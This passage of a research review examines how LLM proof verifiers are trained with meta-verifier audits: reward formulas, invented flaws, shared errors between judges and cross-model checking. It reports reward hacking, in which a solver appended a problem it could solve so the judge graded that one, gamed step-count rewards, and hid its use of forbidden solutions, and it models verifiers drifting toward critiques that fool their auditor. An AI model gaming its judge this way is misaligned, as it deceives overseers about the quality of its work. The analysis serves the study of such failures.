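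Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them would have a similar effect. Suppose the verifier earned the average of the score reward and the audit score. A verifier that accepted every proof without citing a flaw would get at least 0.5 on each, even when the proof has a fatal error. On the illustrative mix of expert scores it would average 0.64, compared with 0.275 under the product. A verifier that invented the factorisation error but gave the expert's score would earn 0.5 instead of 0. The product prevents both problems because a low value for either the score reward or the audit score keeps the total low.

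Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use an intermediate design that adds the rewards for step labels and verdict, but sets the total to 0 if the verdict contradicts the labels. A wrong verdict therefore still gets nothing, even when it agrees with the labels. If the verifier accepts a flawed proof, it must have labelled every step as correct, so it has caught none of the incorrect steps and its step reward is 0. If it rejects a valid proof, it must have labelled some step as incorrect, which also makes the step reward 0. This sum has the same blind spot as Zhang and colleagues' product, and differs from it mainly in giving at least 0.3 for a right verdict with wrong but consistent labels.

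However, it gives partial credit for explanations. If the verifier marks only step 4 of the n⁵ − n proof as wrong, it labels both correct steps properly and catches one of the two incorrect ones, so its reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65.

Kong and colleagues train a verifier with a single reward, their reference-based audit score, which covers both the verdict and the reasons. Their experiment also directly tests whether rewarding reasons improves verdicts on proofs. On the 94 held-out proofs, this verifier had a TNR of 72.1% and a balanced F1 of 69.0%, which were 4.8 and 2.6 points higher than for the one rewarded only for verdicts. Its TPR was about the same. With so few proofs, the TNR gap amounts to only a few verdicts, but nothing suggests that grading the reasons made the verdicts worse.

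In *Beyond the Verdict*, a judge that rejects a program for any reason other than failing to compile earns most of the credit only if it gives an input on which the program fails. Such an input is a witness, meaning directly checkable evidence of a cited flaw. The judge can't earn that credit with an invented bug, because running the input would show that the program doesn't fail. n = 4 is a witness against the claim about n² + 1, but many flaws in proofs, such as a missing justification, have no such witness.

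DeepSeek uses the same product when it trains the proof generator, which must assess its own proof. The generator's reward gives 76% of the weight to the verifier's score for the proof and 24% to the score reward for the self-assessment multiplied by its audit score. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely followed this design when they trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra to write proofs, but they set the weight on self-assessment to zero, so the generator learned only from the scores of its proofs. The system they built with it, with separate verification of every proof, still reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 IMO.

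## Whether audited verifiers give more faithful critiques

A direct test of the audit would compare two verifiers whose training differs only in whether the reward includes the audit score, and have mathematicians count the invented flaws in each one's critiques. No published experiment on proofs seems to do this. Researchers have instead had the meta-verifier grade the critiques, counted correct verdicts, or pointed to contest results.

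### The rise from 0.85 to 0.96

Shao and colleagues kept some of the expert-scored proofs out of training and had the meta-verifier audit the verifier's critiques of them. The average audit score rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after the audit became part of the verifier's reward. The verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before.

Each audit score is 0, 0.5 or 1, so these averages limit the share of critiques in which the meta-verifier could have found a fault. With an average of 0.85, that share was between 15% (if every faulty critique scored 0) and 30% (if every one scored 0.5). With an average of 0.96, it was between 4% and 8%. The share therefore fell from at least 15% to at most 8%.

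Those shares include critiques that cite no flaw, which nearly always score 1. If 40% of the first verifier's critiques cited nothing, the other 60% must have averaged 0.75 to give 0.85 overall. A verifier whose objections were no better could still reach 0.96 by citing nothing in 84% of its critiques. But it would then accept about 84% of the proofs, which would probably lower its score accuracy, so citing no flaws more often is unlikely to explain the whole rise. It could explain part of the rise, because the accuracy gained by no longer marking down some sound proofs could offset the accuracy lost by missing some small flaws.

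A bigger problem is that the same meta-verifier supplied the reward and measured the result. Training favours critiques that this model rates highly, so the average score can rise because the verifier invents fewer flaws or because it invents flaws that the meta-verifier misses. Suppose 20% of the first verifier's critiques rested entirely on invented flaws, and the meta-verifier caught three quarters of them. The average audit score would be 0.85. If the later verifier did this just as often, but the meta-verifier caught only a fifth of these critiques, the average would be 0.96. Testing on held-out proofs does not separate these explanations, because the meta-verifier has the same weaknesses on new proofs.

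Rahman and colleagues saw a crude version of this when they used a learned judge to reward a model for solving mathematics problems. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. The model had learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the judge graded that one. Rules about answer format stopped this. DeepSeek's verifier has fewer ways to exploit its judge because it must also match the expert's score, but a subtler exploit would not show up in an average of the same judge's scores.

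Expert grades of the later critiques would help settle the question, but Shao and colleagues report none. They did check their automatically generated proof scores, and write that these aligned well with expert judgements, but they give no figure. Each score combines many critiques and audits, so it can be right even if some of the critiques contain invented flaws. They also write that when the final model did not fully solve a problem, it typically identified the genuine issues in its own proof. This is evidence about faithfulness, but they give no count, and the three contests they tested contain only four problems that the model did not fully solve.

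### What contest results can and cannot show

The contest results do come from human graders. DeepSeek's experts credited the model with solving five of the six IMO 2025 problems, and gave it 73.8% of the points at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. But they graded proofs, not critiques, and many parts of the system could have helped produce those proofs.

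The audit shapes the verifier whose scores reward the generator, forms part of the generator's own reward, and filters the labels for new training proofs. The system also had a strong base model, several rounds of alternating training, and a search that can write and check thousands of proofs of one problem. Even without the full search, average proof scores on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist rose substantially as the model revised its proofs more often, up to seven times, although DeepSeek's own verifier did the scoring. Shao and colleagues report no generator trained without the audit, so we can't tell how much the audit added to the contest scores.

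A later system allows a partial comparison. Moshkov and colleagues reached gold level at the 2026 IMO, with 30 of 42 points, without an audit in their generator's reward. But one in eight of the worked examples used to train one of the two models they trained (52,016 of 414,890) were audits.

They also compared both models, as verifiers of 300 proofs, with the general Nemotron model they had started from. A model accepted a proof only if all eight of its critiques gave it a 1. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 decided which proofs were correct:

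| Model | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Trained with rewards for its proofs | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Trained on worked examples, including audits | 4.5% | 69.1% |

The model trained on audits accepted the fewest incorrect proofs. The audits may not be the reason, because 57% of its training examples were critiques and the model rewarded only for its proofs also became stricter.

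The last column is more informative about invented flaws. If a model rejected a correct proof, at least one of its eight critiques marked the proof down, presumably for an invented or exaggerated flaw. If each critique independently has the same chance of doing this, a rejection rate of 69.1% implies a chance of 1 − 0.309^(1/8), or about 14%, per critique. If some proofs attract more objections than others, the average is higher. This is not a general rate, because the 300 proofs include unusually many difficult ones and the jury may have missed real flaws. But imitating audits evidently did not stop the model from objecting to sound proofs.

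### Rewarding reasons and measuring verdicts

Some developers still train proof verifiers on verdicts alone. In *ProofVerifier* (2026), for example, the verifier writes a long analysis, but the reward depends only on whether its final verdict matches the proof's label. The closest thing to a controlled test of the alternative is the comparison by Kong and colleagues of a verifier rewarded for verdicts with one rewarded for reasons as well. They then added three further improvements to the second verifier, one after another. These are the results on the 94 held-out proofs, in per cent:

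| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Rewarded for verdicts | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| … with more expert-analysed proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| … and with repaired valid proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| … and with eight acceptances required | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

Kong and colleagues do not report how many proofs were valid and how many were invalid, but the last row fits 27 of 34 valid proofs accepted and 51 of 60 invalid ones rejected. With that split, the 4.8-point gain in TNR from rewarding reasons would be about three proofs, and it would be fewer than five even if all 94 were invalid. A rate near 70% on 60 proofs has a standard error of about six points, which is more than the gain. Testing both verifiers on the same proofs removes some of this uncertainty, but the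 published averages are not enough to work out how much.

The test also scored only verdicts, so a verifier got full credit for rejecting an invalid proof even if it invented the reason. Each of the 94 proofs comes with an expert analysis, and Kong and colleagues had used such analyses to score the reasons given by eleven other models. They do not report such scores for either verifier, though the scores would have shown directly whether rewarding reasons made the reasons better.

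Changes to the training data made a much larger difference. The extra expert-analysed proofs were mostly invalid, and adding them cut TPR so much that balanced F1 fell back to 66.4%. Adding about 1,200 repaired valid proofs then raised balanced F1 by 12.7 points, compared with 2.6 points from rewarding reasons. Part of that increase only reversed the earlier drop, and the two data changes together added 10.1 points. Kong and colleagues compared the two rewards only before they balanced the training set, so rewarding reasons might have a larger or smaller effect with the balanced data.

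Requiring eight acceptances added another 3.0 points, slightly more than rewarding reasons did, and needed no further training. TPR fell two points, from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the eight checks made independent errors, only about 19% of valid proofs (0.814⁸) would have passed all of them, so the verifier must reject the same few valid proofs nearly every time. These rejections look more like the result of a standard that differs from the experts' than of flaws invented at random.

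In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) got a larger gain from repeated checks, using GPT-5-mini without any training. Their method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as one check reports an error. On 300 human-graded solutions to olympiad problems, balanced F1 rose from 78.0% to 84.9%, while TPR fell from 92.3% to 85.7%. Majority voting among repeated checks barely helped.

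### Self-criticism against voting

Rahman and colleagues' comparison of meta-critique with voting tests whether a model's criticism of its own verification, which nothing outside the model checks, makes better training data than a vote. The table gives the F1 of the trained verifiers for finding the first wrong step in ProcessBench solutions. One version of the trained model outputs only a label for each step, and the other explains each label first:

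| Source of training data | Model calls per example | F1, labels only | F1, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verification | 1 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Meta-critique | 3 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the verdict | 16 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the verdict, then meta-critique | 18 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 16 | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Step voting beat meta-critique for both versions but used more than five times as many calls. For the version with labels only, meta-critique gained almost a point per call beyond the first, while step voting gained about a quarter of a point. Since the first few extra calls probably help most, a fair comparison would need a vote among three verifications, which Rahman and colleagues did not test. Meta-critique was also less dependable on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, which includes olympiad problems, the version with explanations scored 56.6 with meta-critique,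 slightly below its 57.0 with single verifications.

An F1 score on ProcessBench does not measure faithfulness, because a verifier gets credit for picking the right step even if its explanation is false. The researchers' check of 788 steps has the same limit. It also compared only step voting with single verification, so there are no human labels to test whether meta-critique made the verifications more accurate.

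Explanations seem to matter when a verifier supplies rewards. Rahman and colleagues used each version of the verifier, both trained on step votes, to train a smaller model to solve mathematics problems. The version with explanations was worse at finding the first wrong step (65.7 against 67.5), but the model trained with it answered 41.1% of the test problems correctly, compared with 34.0% for the other. Nobody checked whether the explanations were true, so the experiment cannot show whether more faithful ones would have helped more.

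### Counting invented flaws directly

*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) describes a training method from the company Superficial Labs that multiplies format, score and audit rewards, as DeepSeek's does. Ball claims that the company's verifiers invented issues 19% of the time without a meta-verifier and 4% with one, but presents no study to support these figures. The paper does not describe the sample, say who judged the issues, or explain whether the percentages count issues or critiques. None of its ablations removes the meta-verifier. The method also discards any issue that the meta-verifier rejects, so some of the drop could come from deleting issues after the verifier has written them.

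Better evidence comes from outside proof verification. Li and colleagues' judge of written responses gave unreliable critiques less often when its reward included critique quality. Zhang and colleagues started with OmniVerifier-7B, an image verifier trained on verdicts alone, and trained it further by multiplying the rewards for verdict and location. This joint training nearly doubled the share of errors it located, while its verdict accuracy rose by about one point. Some of the gain in locating errors may come from practice at drawing boxes. Still, a test that scored only verdicts, like the one on the 94 proofs, would have missed most of the improvement.

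For proofs, Huang and colleagues provide a rare count by hand, although it covers ordinary models and has no comparison with and without an audit. They looked at solutions that the human graders had given full marks and a verifier had rejected, and sorted the verifier's objections into three groups:

| Verifier | Cases reviewed | Unfounded objection | Minor error | Critical error that the graders missed |
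|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Nearly all the objections from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weakest of the four, were unfounded. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 together, only four of 30 objections were unfounded, and in 17 cases the verifier had found a critical error that the graders overlooked. The samples are small, and the researchers had a reason to side with the verifiers, since every rejection that turned out to be right made their method look better. But if even half of those 17 errors are real, a study that relied on the graders' marks would count many correct objections as invented flaws, and could rate a verifier as less faithful for finding errors the experts missed.

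## When the meta-verifier shares the verifier's mistakes

A meta-verifier is independent of a verifier if it is equally likely to accept a false objection whether or not the verifier tends to raise it. If the two share mistakes, the meta-verifier is more likely to accept the false objections the verifier tends to raise, which are the ones it needs to reject.

One version of step 3 in the n⁵ − n proof relies on Fermat's little theorem, which has two common forms. In the first, n⁴ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5, provided 5 does not divide n. In the second, which the proof uses, n⁵ and n leave the same remainder when divided by 5, for every n. A verifier that confuses the two would wrongly object that the step fails when 5 divides n, and a meta-verifier with the same confusion would confirm the objection.

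DeepSeekMath-V2 makes shared mistakes likely, because Shao and colleagues trained one model to both verify proofs and audit the verifications. In each training round, they started the proof generator from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, they started the verifier from weights that combined the previous round's proving and verifying skills. In the search on the hardest competition problems, a single model wrote and checked all the proofs. A misconception in those weights can affect the proof, the critique and the audit.

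A shared mistake can also enter the training labels. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced expert scores. The label is the lowest score that any critique gave the proof, if enough of the critiques with that score pass their audits. If the false objection about Fermat's theorem passes, a sound proof gets a label of 0.5, and the next verifier earns the full score reward for repeating the objection. The score reward normally trains the verifier to match expert judgement, but here it would reinforce the mistake.

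### What repeated audits can remove

Suppose five audits judge the same critique and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong is:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

If five audits err independently, each with probability 20%, their majority is wrong on about 6% of critiques. Suppose instead that all five audits have half of their errors in common. On 10% of critiques, a shared mistake makes every audit wrong. On the other 90%, each audit errs independently with probability 1/9, which keeps its overall error rate at 20%. The majority is then wrong on about 11% of critiques (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0115 ≈ 0.110).

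More audits reduce only the independent part:

| Number of audits | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 10.0% |

Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two always err together. In the example with shared errors, ρ is 0.44, so five audits are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of audits is worth more than 1/ρ, or 2.25, independent ones.

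Measured correlations between language models are about this large. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 pairs that 100 people had also judged. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

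Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges built from five small open models and found a lower correlation between their errors, 0.21, which made the ten judges worth 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

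Neither experiment used proofs. Kohli's questions include many on which people disagree, and Hossain and colleagues had judges choose the better of two responses. Proofs leave less room for taste, which might lower the correlation between judges' errors. But DeepSeek's repeated audits of a critique come from one model, and Hossain and colleagues found that errors were more correlated between two judges trained from the same model with different random seeds (0.36 to 0.39) than between different models (0.24 on average).

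### Reviews by the same model and by a different one

A model can fail to notice its own errors because it sees its earlier reasoning or because it reasons the same way again. Shao and colleagues found that, before they trained their generator to assess itself, it tended to call its proofs correct in the same response that contained them, where it could see its earlier reasoning, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. *QED* (2026) describes a system for proving open problems whose first version used one model to write and verify proofs in different sessions. The verifier still often missed subtle flaws, though the paper gives no counts.

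In *TCS-BENCH*, Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) had a proof-search system attempt 300 theorems from theoretical computer science papers, once with Gemini 3.1 Pro and once with Gemini 3.7 Flash. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated checks were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so more checks would seldom change the result. Unanimity doesn't show that the checks were wrong, since a perfect judge would be unanimous too, and the paper doesn't report how accurate the self-checks were.

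Its evidence for cross-checking is better. One model wrote eight critiques of the other's proof. If it accepted the proof in at most half of them, the system submitted the critic's own proof instead. The two runs had solved 162 and 165 theorems, and 217 between them, so both runs solved 110 and exactly one run solved 107. The system submitted a correct proof for 213, so it chose correctly on 103 of those 107. An automatic grader with access to the published proofs judged which proofs were correct, and it agreed with experts on just over 90% of a labelled sample. Both models come from Google, so different models from one developer can apparently be independent enough for cross-checking to help.

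The gain from using a different model as the checker is hard to separate from the gain from using a better one. *PROVE* (2026), a method for catching false answers to questions about medical images, reports an AUROC of 0.821 when a different model checks the answers and 0.726 when each model checks its own. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good answer scores better than a randomly chosen bad one.) But GPT-5.4 did all the cross-checking, and it was the best self-checker, at 0.801 compared with about 0.65 for the others. Some of the improvement must come from replacing weaker checkers with GPT-5.4.

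*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tried to measure the effect directly. The study used 30 Korean texts rather than proofs, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 and split evenly between computer code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each text contained five planted errors, such as a wrong fact or a contradiction, for a total of 150. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the texts under four conditions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed them under two, with and without the original request. Each condition had 90 reviews, or 900 in all.

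A program matched each finding to the planted errors and counted the rest as false. Song excluded some failed or doubtful sessions, which left these totals:

| Reviewer | Reviews counted | True findings | False findings | True per review | False per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the writer | 306 | 374 | 1,106 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Different model | 524 | 771 | 1,988 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

The raw totals make the different models look twice as productive, but those models also wrote many more reviews. Per review, they found slightly more real errors and reported slightly more false ones. In both groups, about a quarter of the findings were true (25% and 28%). Some of the false findings may be real errors that nobody planted, and Song did not check the matching program by hand.

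Using different models helped because each found errors the other missed. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 errors and one by GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 errors in common. Together they found 85, whereas two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 64 between them. If the two models' reviews had been independent, they would have found about 96 together, so different models' findings also overlap more than chance would predict. Adding a third model raised the total only to 87.

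On the 29 texts that GPT-5.4 successfully reviewed twice, its two reviews together found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports adding a strong second reviewer, but it does not show that the benefit comes from using a different model.

The result also applies more to verification than to audits. Song's reviewers searched a text for errors, as a proof verifier does, and were not asked to judge another model's findings. A different model also raised false alarms. By a keyword count, gaps in the reviewer's knowledge caused 187 of the 1,995 false findings from different models, and most of those 187 claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. An auditor with such gaps could reject a sound critique that relies on a theorem or notation it does not know.

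### Critiques that come to suit a fixed meta-verifier

Shared mistakes exist before the audit becomes part of the reward. Training can add a separate problem, learned persuasion, in which the verifier drifts towards critiques that its particular meta-verifier tends to accept, whether or not they are correct. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because an invented flaw that passes the audit gets the same reward as a real one and is reinforced just as strongly.

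Suppose a meta-verifier accepts only 5% of invented calculation errors, because it can redo the calculation, but 60% of invented complaints that a step lacks justification. If 90% of the verifier's invented flaws are calculation errors at first and the rest are complaints about justification, the meta-verifier accepts 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5% of all invented flaws. Training discourages invented calculation errors much more strongly than invented complaints about justification. Once those complaints make up 90% of the invented flaws, the meta-verifier accepts 54.5% of all invented flaws, even though it has not changed.

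Repeating the audit makes this worse. A majority of five audits would accept an invented calculation error about 0.1% of the time, but an invented complaint about justification 68% of the time, because majority voting raises the acceptance rate of any complaint that a single audit accepts more than half the time. An independent meta-verifier would not prevent the drift either, since training would then favour the critiques that the new model wrongly accepts.

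No published measurement shows this happening to a proof verifier, though models have learned to exploit model-based rewards in other settings. DeepSeek's average audit score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, which could reflect either real improvement or drift.

Rahman and colleagues used a fixed judge to reward a model for solving mathematics problems, and the model exploited the reward in several ways. Besides appending problems, as described earlier, it split simple operations into many small steps when the reward included the share of correct steps. When the reward was instead divided by the number of steps, it put the whole solution into one step. Those two exploits relied partly on the reward formula and partly on the judge, which marked few steps as wrong in very long solutions. Another experiment had no judge and rewarded agreement among 16 solutions to the same problem. It worked at first,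 but after 150 training steps the model had learned to give identical wrong answers. Agreement between copies of one model is therefore a risky reward, and this includes agreement between repeated audits by one meta-verifier.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a similar failure with a model-based judge. During training, an agent began filling its outputs with increasingly complex code-like text, and the judge passed outputs it should have failed. Adding a style check stopped this.

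The closest case to an invented flaw concerns explanations. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, mathematics problems along with a set of worked solutions that included the answer, and told it not to use them. When a reward model picked the best of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%. Most of that rise was probably legitimate, because the advantage from having the solutions in the prompt fell slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points. But the model was still using the solutions, and the share of responses that admitted it fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

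The reward model could not tell when an explanation was misleading, because it saw only the response. When Ferreira and colleagues also showed it what the model answered without the forbidden solution, misleading explanations became less common. A meta-verifier has the proof, so it can check whether a cited flaw is there. It has the reward model's problem only when the flaw is too hard for it to check.

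In most of these cases, researchers noticed the problem because they could compare the reward with another measure, such as accuracy on test problems. A critique has no such outside measure unless experts grade it or it includes evidence that a program can check.

### Changing, retraining and checking the meta-verifier

The obvious remedy for shared mistakes is to use a different model as the meta-verifier. Hossain and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate how much that might help. If a judge errs 8% of the time, like the three strong models, a second judge of the same quality with an error correlation of 0.56 would repeat about 60% of the first judge's mistakes. If its errors were independent, it would repeat 8%. A small open model that errs 34% of the time, with a correlation of 0.07, would repeat about 45% of the mistakes, but it would also reject about a third of the first judge's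 correct decisions.

That trade-off is a problem under DeepSeek's reward, where a wrongly rejected critique can earn nothing. A better candidate would be a smaller model that is both different and accurate. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* found that, with suitable prompts, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-35B could verify competition proofs about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nobody seems to have measured whether such a model makes different mistakes from the verifier, as it would need to do to be useful here.

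When a verifier has learned to persuade the meta-verifier, the meta-verifier needs retraining on the verifier's current critiques. In the example above, the new training data would contain many invented complaints about justification, which the meta-verifier could learn to reject. The verifier might then exploit another weakness, so one round of retraining is unlikely to be enough. Wang and colleagues update their MetaRM throughout training for this reason, and Rahman and colleagues suggest updating the judge alongside the solver as future work.

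The fresh critiques need grades from a source other than the meta-verifier. If it is retrained on grades from its own audits, it learns to repeat its existing mistakes, including those it shares with the verifier. Kong and colleagues' reference-based audit could supply the grades, but only for proofs that experts have analysed.

Spot checks by experts can detect both problems. Experts should sample critiques that cite a flaw and received an audit score of 1, because any undetected invented flaw would be among them. If 5% of these critiques contain an invented flaw, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one. If the rate later climbs to 20%, the expected number in the sample rises from five to 20, which is hard to miss. A sample of 100 is too small to measure a rate near 1%, since it would contain no invented flaw 37% of the time.

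Grading a hundred critiques per training round takes much less work than grading enough to train a meta-verifier. The experts should grade them without seeing the audits, so that a persuasive audit does not influence them. Grading the sample cannot correct the rewards the verifier has already received, but a rise in the meta-verifier's error rate would be a reason to retrain it before the next round.

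## Whether judging a critique is easier than finding a flaw

A meta-verifier that is no more capable than the verifier can still catch the verifier's mistakes if judging a critique is easier than finding a flaw from scratch. Shao and colleagues conclude that it is, based on their experts' experience of labelling new proofs by reviewing flaws that the verifier cited. They also state that language models need fewer examples to learn to judge critiques. They give no figures for either claim, but both helped persuade them that automatic labels could replace expert scores in the last two training rounds.

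### One claim against many

A cited flaw is one claim about one place in a proof, while "no flaws" is a claim about every step. Suppose a proof has 14 steps, about the average in Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' corpus, and a model has a 95% chance of judging each step correctly, independently of the others. The model then has a 95% chance of judging the cited step correctly, but only a 49% chance of judging all 14 correctly (0.95¹⁴).

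The critique with the counterexample n = 4 is the ideal case because checking it takes less work than finding the flaw. A verifier has to suspect step 3 of the n⁵ − n proof and then test the claim about n² + 1, while a meta-verifier only has to compute 4² + 1 = 17 and confirm that 5 does not divide it.

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) build a method for comparing models that relies on a claimed error being easier to check than a whole proof. They argue that certifying a 50-page proof may be infeasible even when checking one disputed step is feasible. They call a field "witness-admitting" if wrong answers come with evidence of error, such as a counterexample or an algebra slip, that someone can check from a short excerpt. A confirmed witness proves that an answer is wrong, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the answer is right.

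The argument extends the more familiar claim that checking a solution is easier than producing it. Pandit and colleagues asked the three models that wrote the solutions in Hard2Verify to verify their own work. On all but a few problems, each model labelled a larger share of steps correctly as a verifier than it had got right as a solver. That is a low bar, because a model that accepts every step would get the same share in both roles. A higher share as a verifier means only that the model rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

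### One model, whole proofs and single flaws

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* comes closest to testing directly whether judging a critique is easier than finding a flaw. The Stanford researchers had gpt-oss-120b judge whole solutions to research-level problems from FirstProof-Eval. They also gave it the problem, the solution and one proposed error, and asked whether that error invalidates the solution. Its AUROC was 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on single errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

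Some of that gap may come from the choice of items, because a set of proposed errors can include many that are easy to dismiss. The labels matter too. For their training data, the researchers treated every error proposed in a valid solution as harmless or false. In an invalid solution, they counted a proposed error as substantial if a model with the reference answer confirmed it in at least three of five checks, and discarded the rest. If they built the test set the same way, it leaves out many disputed errors, which are the hardest to judge.

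The researchers also built a complete verifier on this idea. It splits a solution into ever smaller parts and searches each part for errors. A second component, the validator, then classifies each proposed error as not real, minor or substantial, and a single error that it confirms as substantial is enough to reject the solution. The table shows the percentage of invalid solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected when it could wrongly reject at most 5% of the valid ones:

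| Benchmark | Votes on the whole solution | Errors judged one at a time | Errors judged by a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

The more thorough search probably accounts for part of the improvement in the middle column. Extra votes on whole solutions would not have produced the same improvement, because the rejection rate levelled off as the researchers added votes.

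The last column is relevant to DeepSeek's claim about learning. Training the validator helped a great deal on Putnam100 and a little on FirstProof-Eval, whose problems it had not seen in training, but not on Hard2Verify. A model can therefore learn to judge errors and apply the skill to new problems. No published experiment seems to test whether it needs fewer examples than a model learning to judge whole proofs, which would require training both on equal numbers of examples.

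Even if one alleged flaw is easy to judge, a proof with many of them may be hard to judge. Suppose the search proposes 20 false errors in a valid proof, and the validator has an independent 5% chance of wrongly confirming each one. It then has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of confirming at least one and rejecting the proof. The researchers limit this risk by running the validator several times on each alleged error and setting a threshold for how often it must confirm the error.

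### Complaints that are hard to settle

Many complaints come without a counterexample. Suppose a proof goes from A to B in one step, and the complaint is that B doesn't follow. To reject the complaint, the meta-verifier has to prove that B follows from A. To confirm it, the meta-verifier has to find a case where A holds and B fails, or decide that the gap is too large to leave to the reader. If the disputed line is "the theorem now follows easily", settling the complaint can be as hard as proving the theorem.

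Checking a complaint that something is missing may also require reading more than one passage. A sound critique of the VerifierBench proof about the circle would be that it never shows that a minimum exists. To confirm this, a meta-verifier has to read the whole proof, since the argument could be anywhere in it. It also has to know whether existence is routine in this setting or the main difficulty of the problem. Such complaints matter because unjustified leaps made up nearly half of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed in Kong and colleagues' analysis.

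Whether a complaint about omitted detail is valid depends on a standard as well as on the mathematics. Huang and colleagues reviewed objections to proofs with full marks and wrote that whether some of the objections count as errors depends "entirely on subjective criteria". Marro and colleagues make the standard explicit by letting a critic claim that an answer is too obscure to verify within a fixed budget. A judge can test that claim, but the result depends on the judge, because a weaker model may be unable to fill a gap that a specialist fills in a minute.

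An audit must also decide whether the cited flaw justifies the score. The calculation 4² + 1 = 17 shows that the claim in step 3 is false, but it doesn't show whether the proof deserves 0.5 or 0. To decide between those scores, the meta-verifier has to see that an argument from remainders can replace the claim and that the rest of the proof still holds.

### Audits that only look easy

Marro and colleagues tested how well weak models can judge critiques. Eight models wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics, answered one another's questions and criticized the answers. The critic and the answering model could then debate each critique, and the remaining models voted on it. Humans decided the cases where the vote was not unanimous.

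Marro and colleagues also had single models judge the complaints. All eight consistently agreed with the human judges, even GPT-3.5, which was by far the worst at answering the questions. Ranking the models by any one judge's verdicts gave almost the same order as ranking them by the human verdicts. The researchers conclude that in their method, judging a complaint is easier than writing a question or answering one.

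The result provides little evidence about invented flaws because there were so few of them. Of the 618 complaints that an answer was wrong, the voting models unanimously upheld 566 and rejected 10. A judge that upheld every complaint would therefore have been right most of the time. The judges also read the debate, in which the answering model could admit the error. In one published example it did, and every judge upheld the complaint except GPT-3.5, which ruled for the answering model while describing the complaint as valid.

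A judge can also reach a verdict without properly checking the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines how judges go wrong on puzzles and programming tasks after reading arguments by other models. In two of its model pairings, 92–100% of the wrong acceptances on programming problems involved a shortcut, most often repeating another model's claim as if that verified it. Other judges checked the answer against the answering model's account of the task instead of the original problem.

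An auditor can reject the invented claim that the factorisation of n⁵ − n expands to n⁵ + n by multiplying out the factors. An auditor that repeats the false expansion instead will confirm the critique, and its task is easier only because it skips this check.

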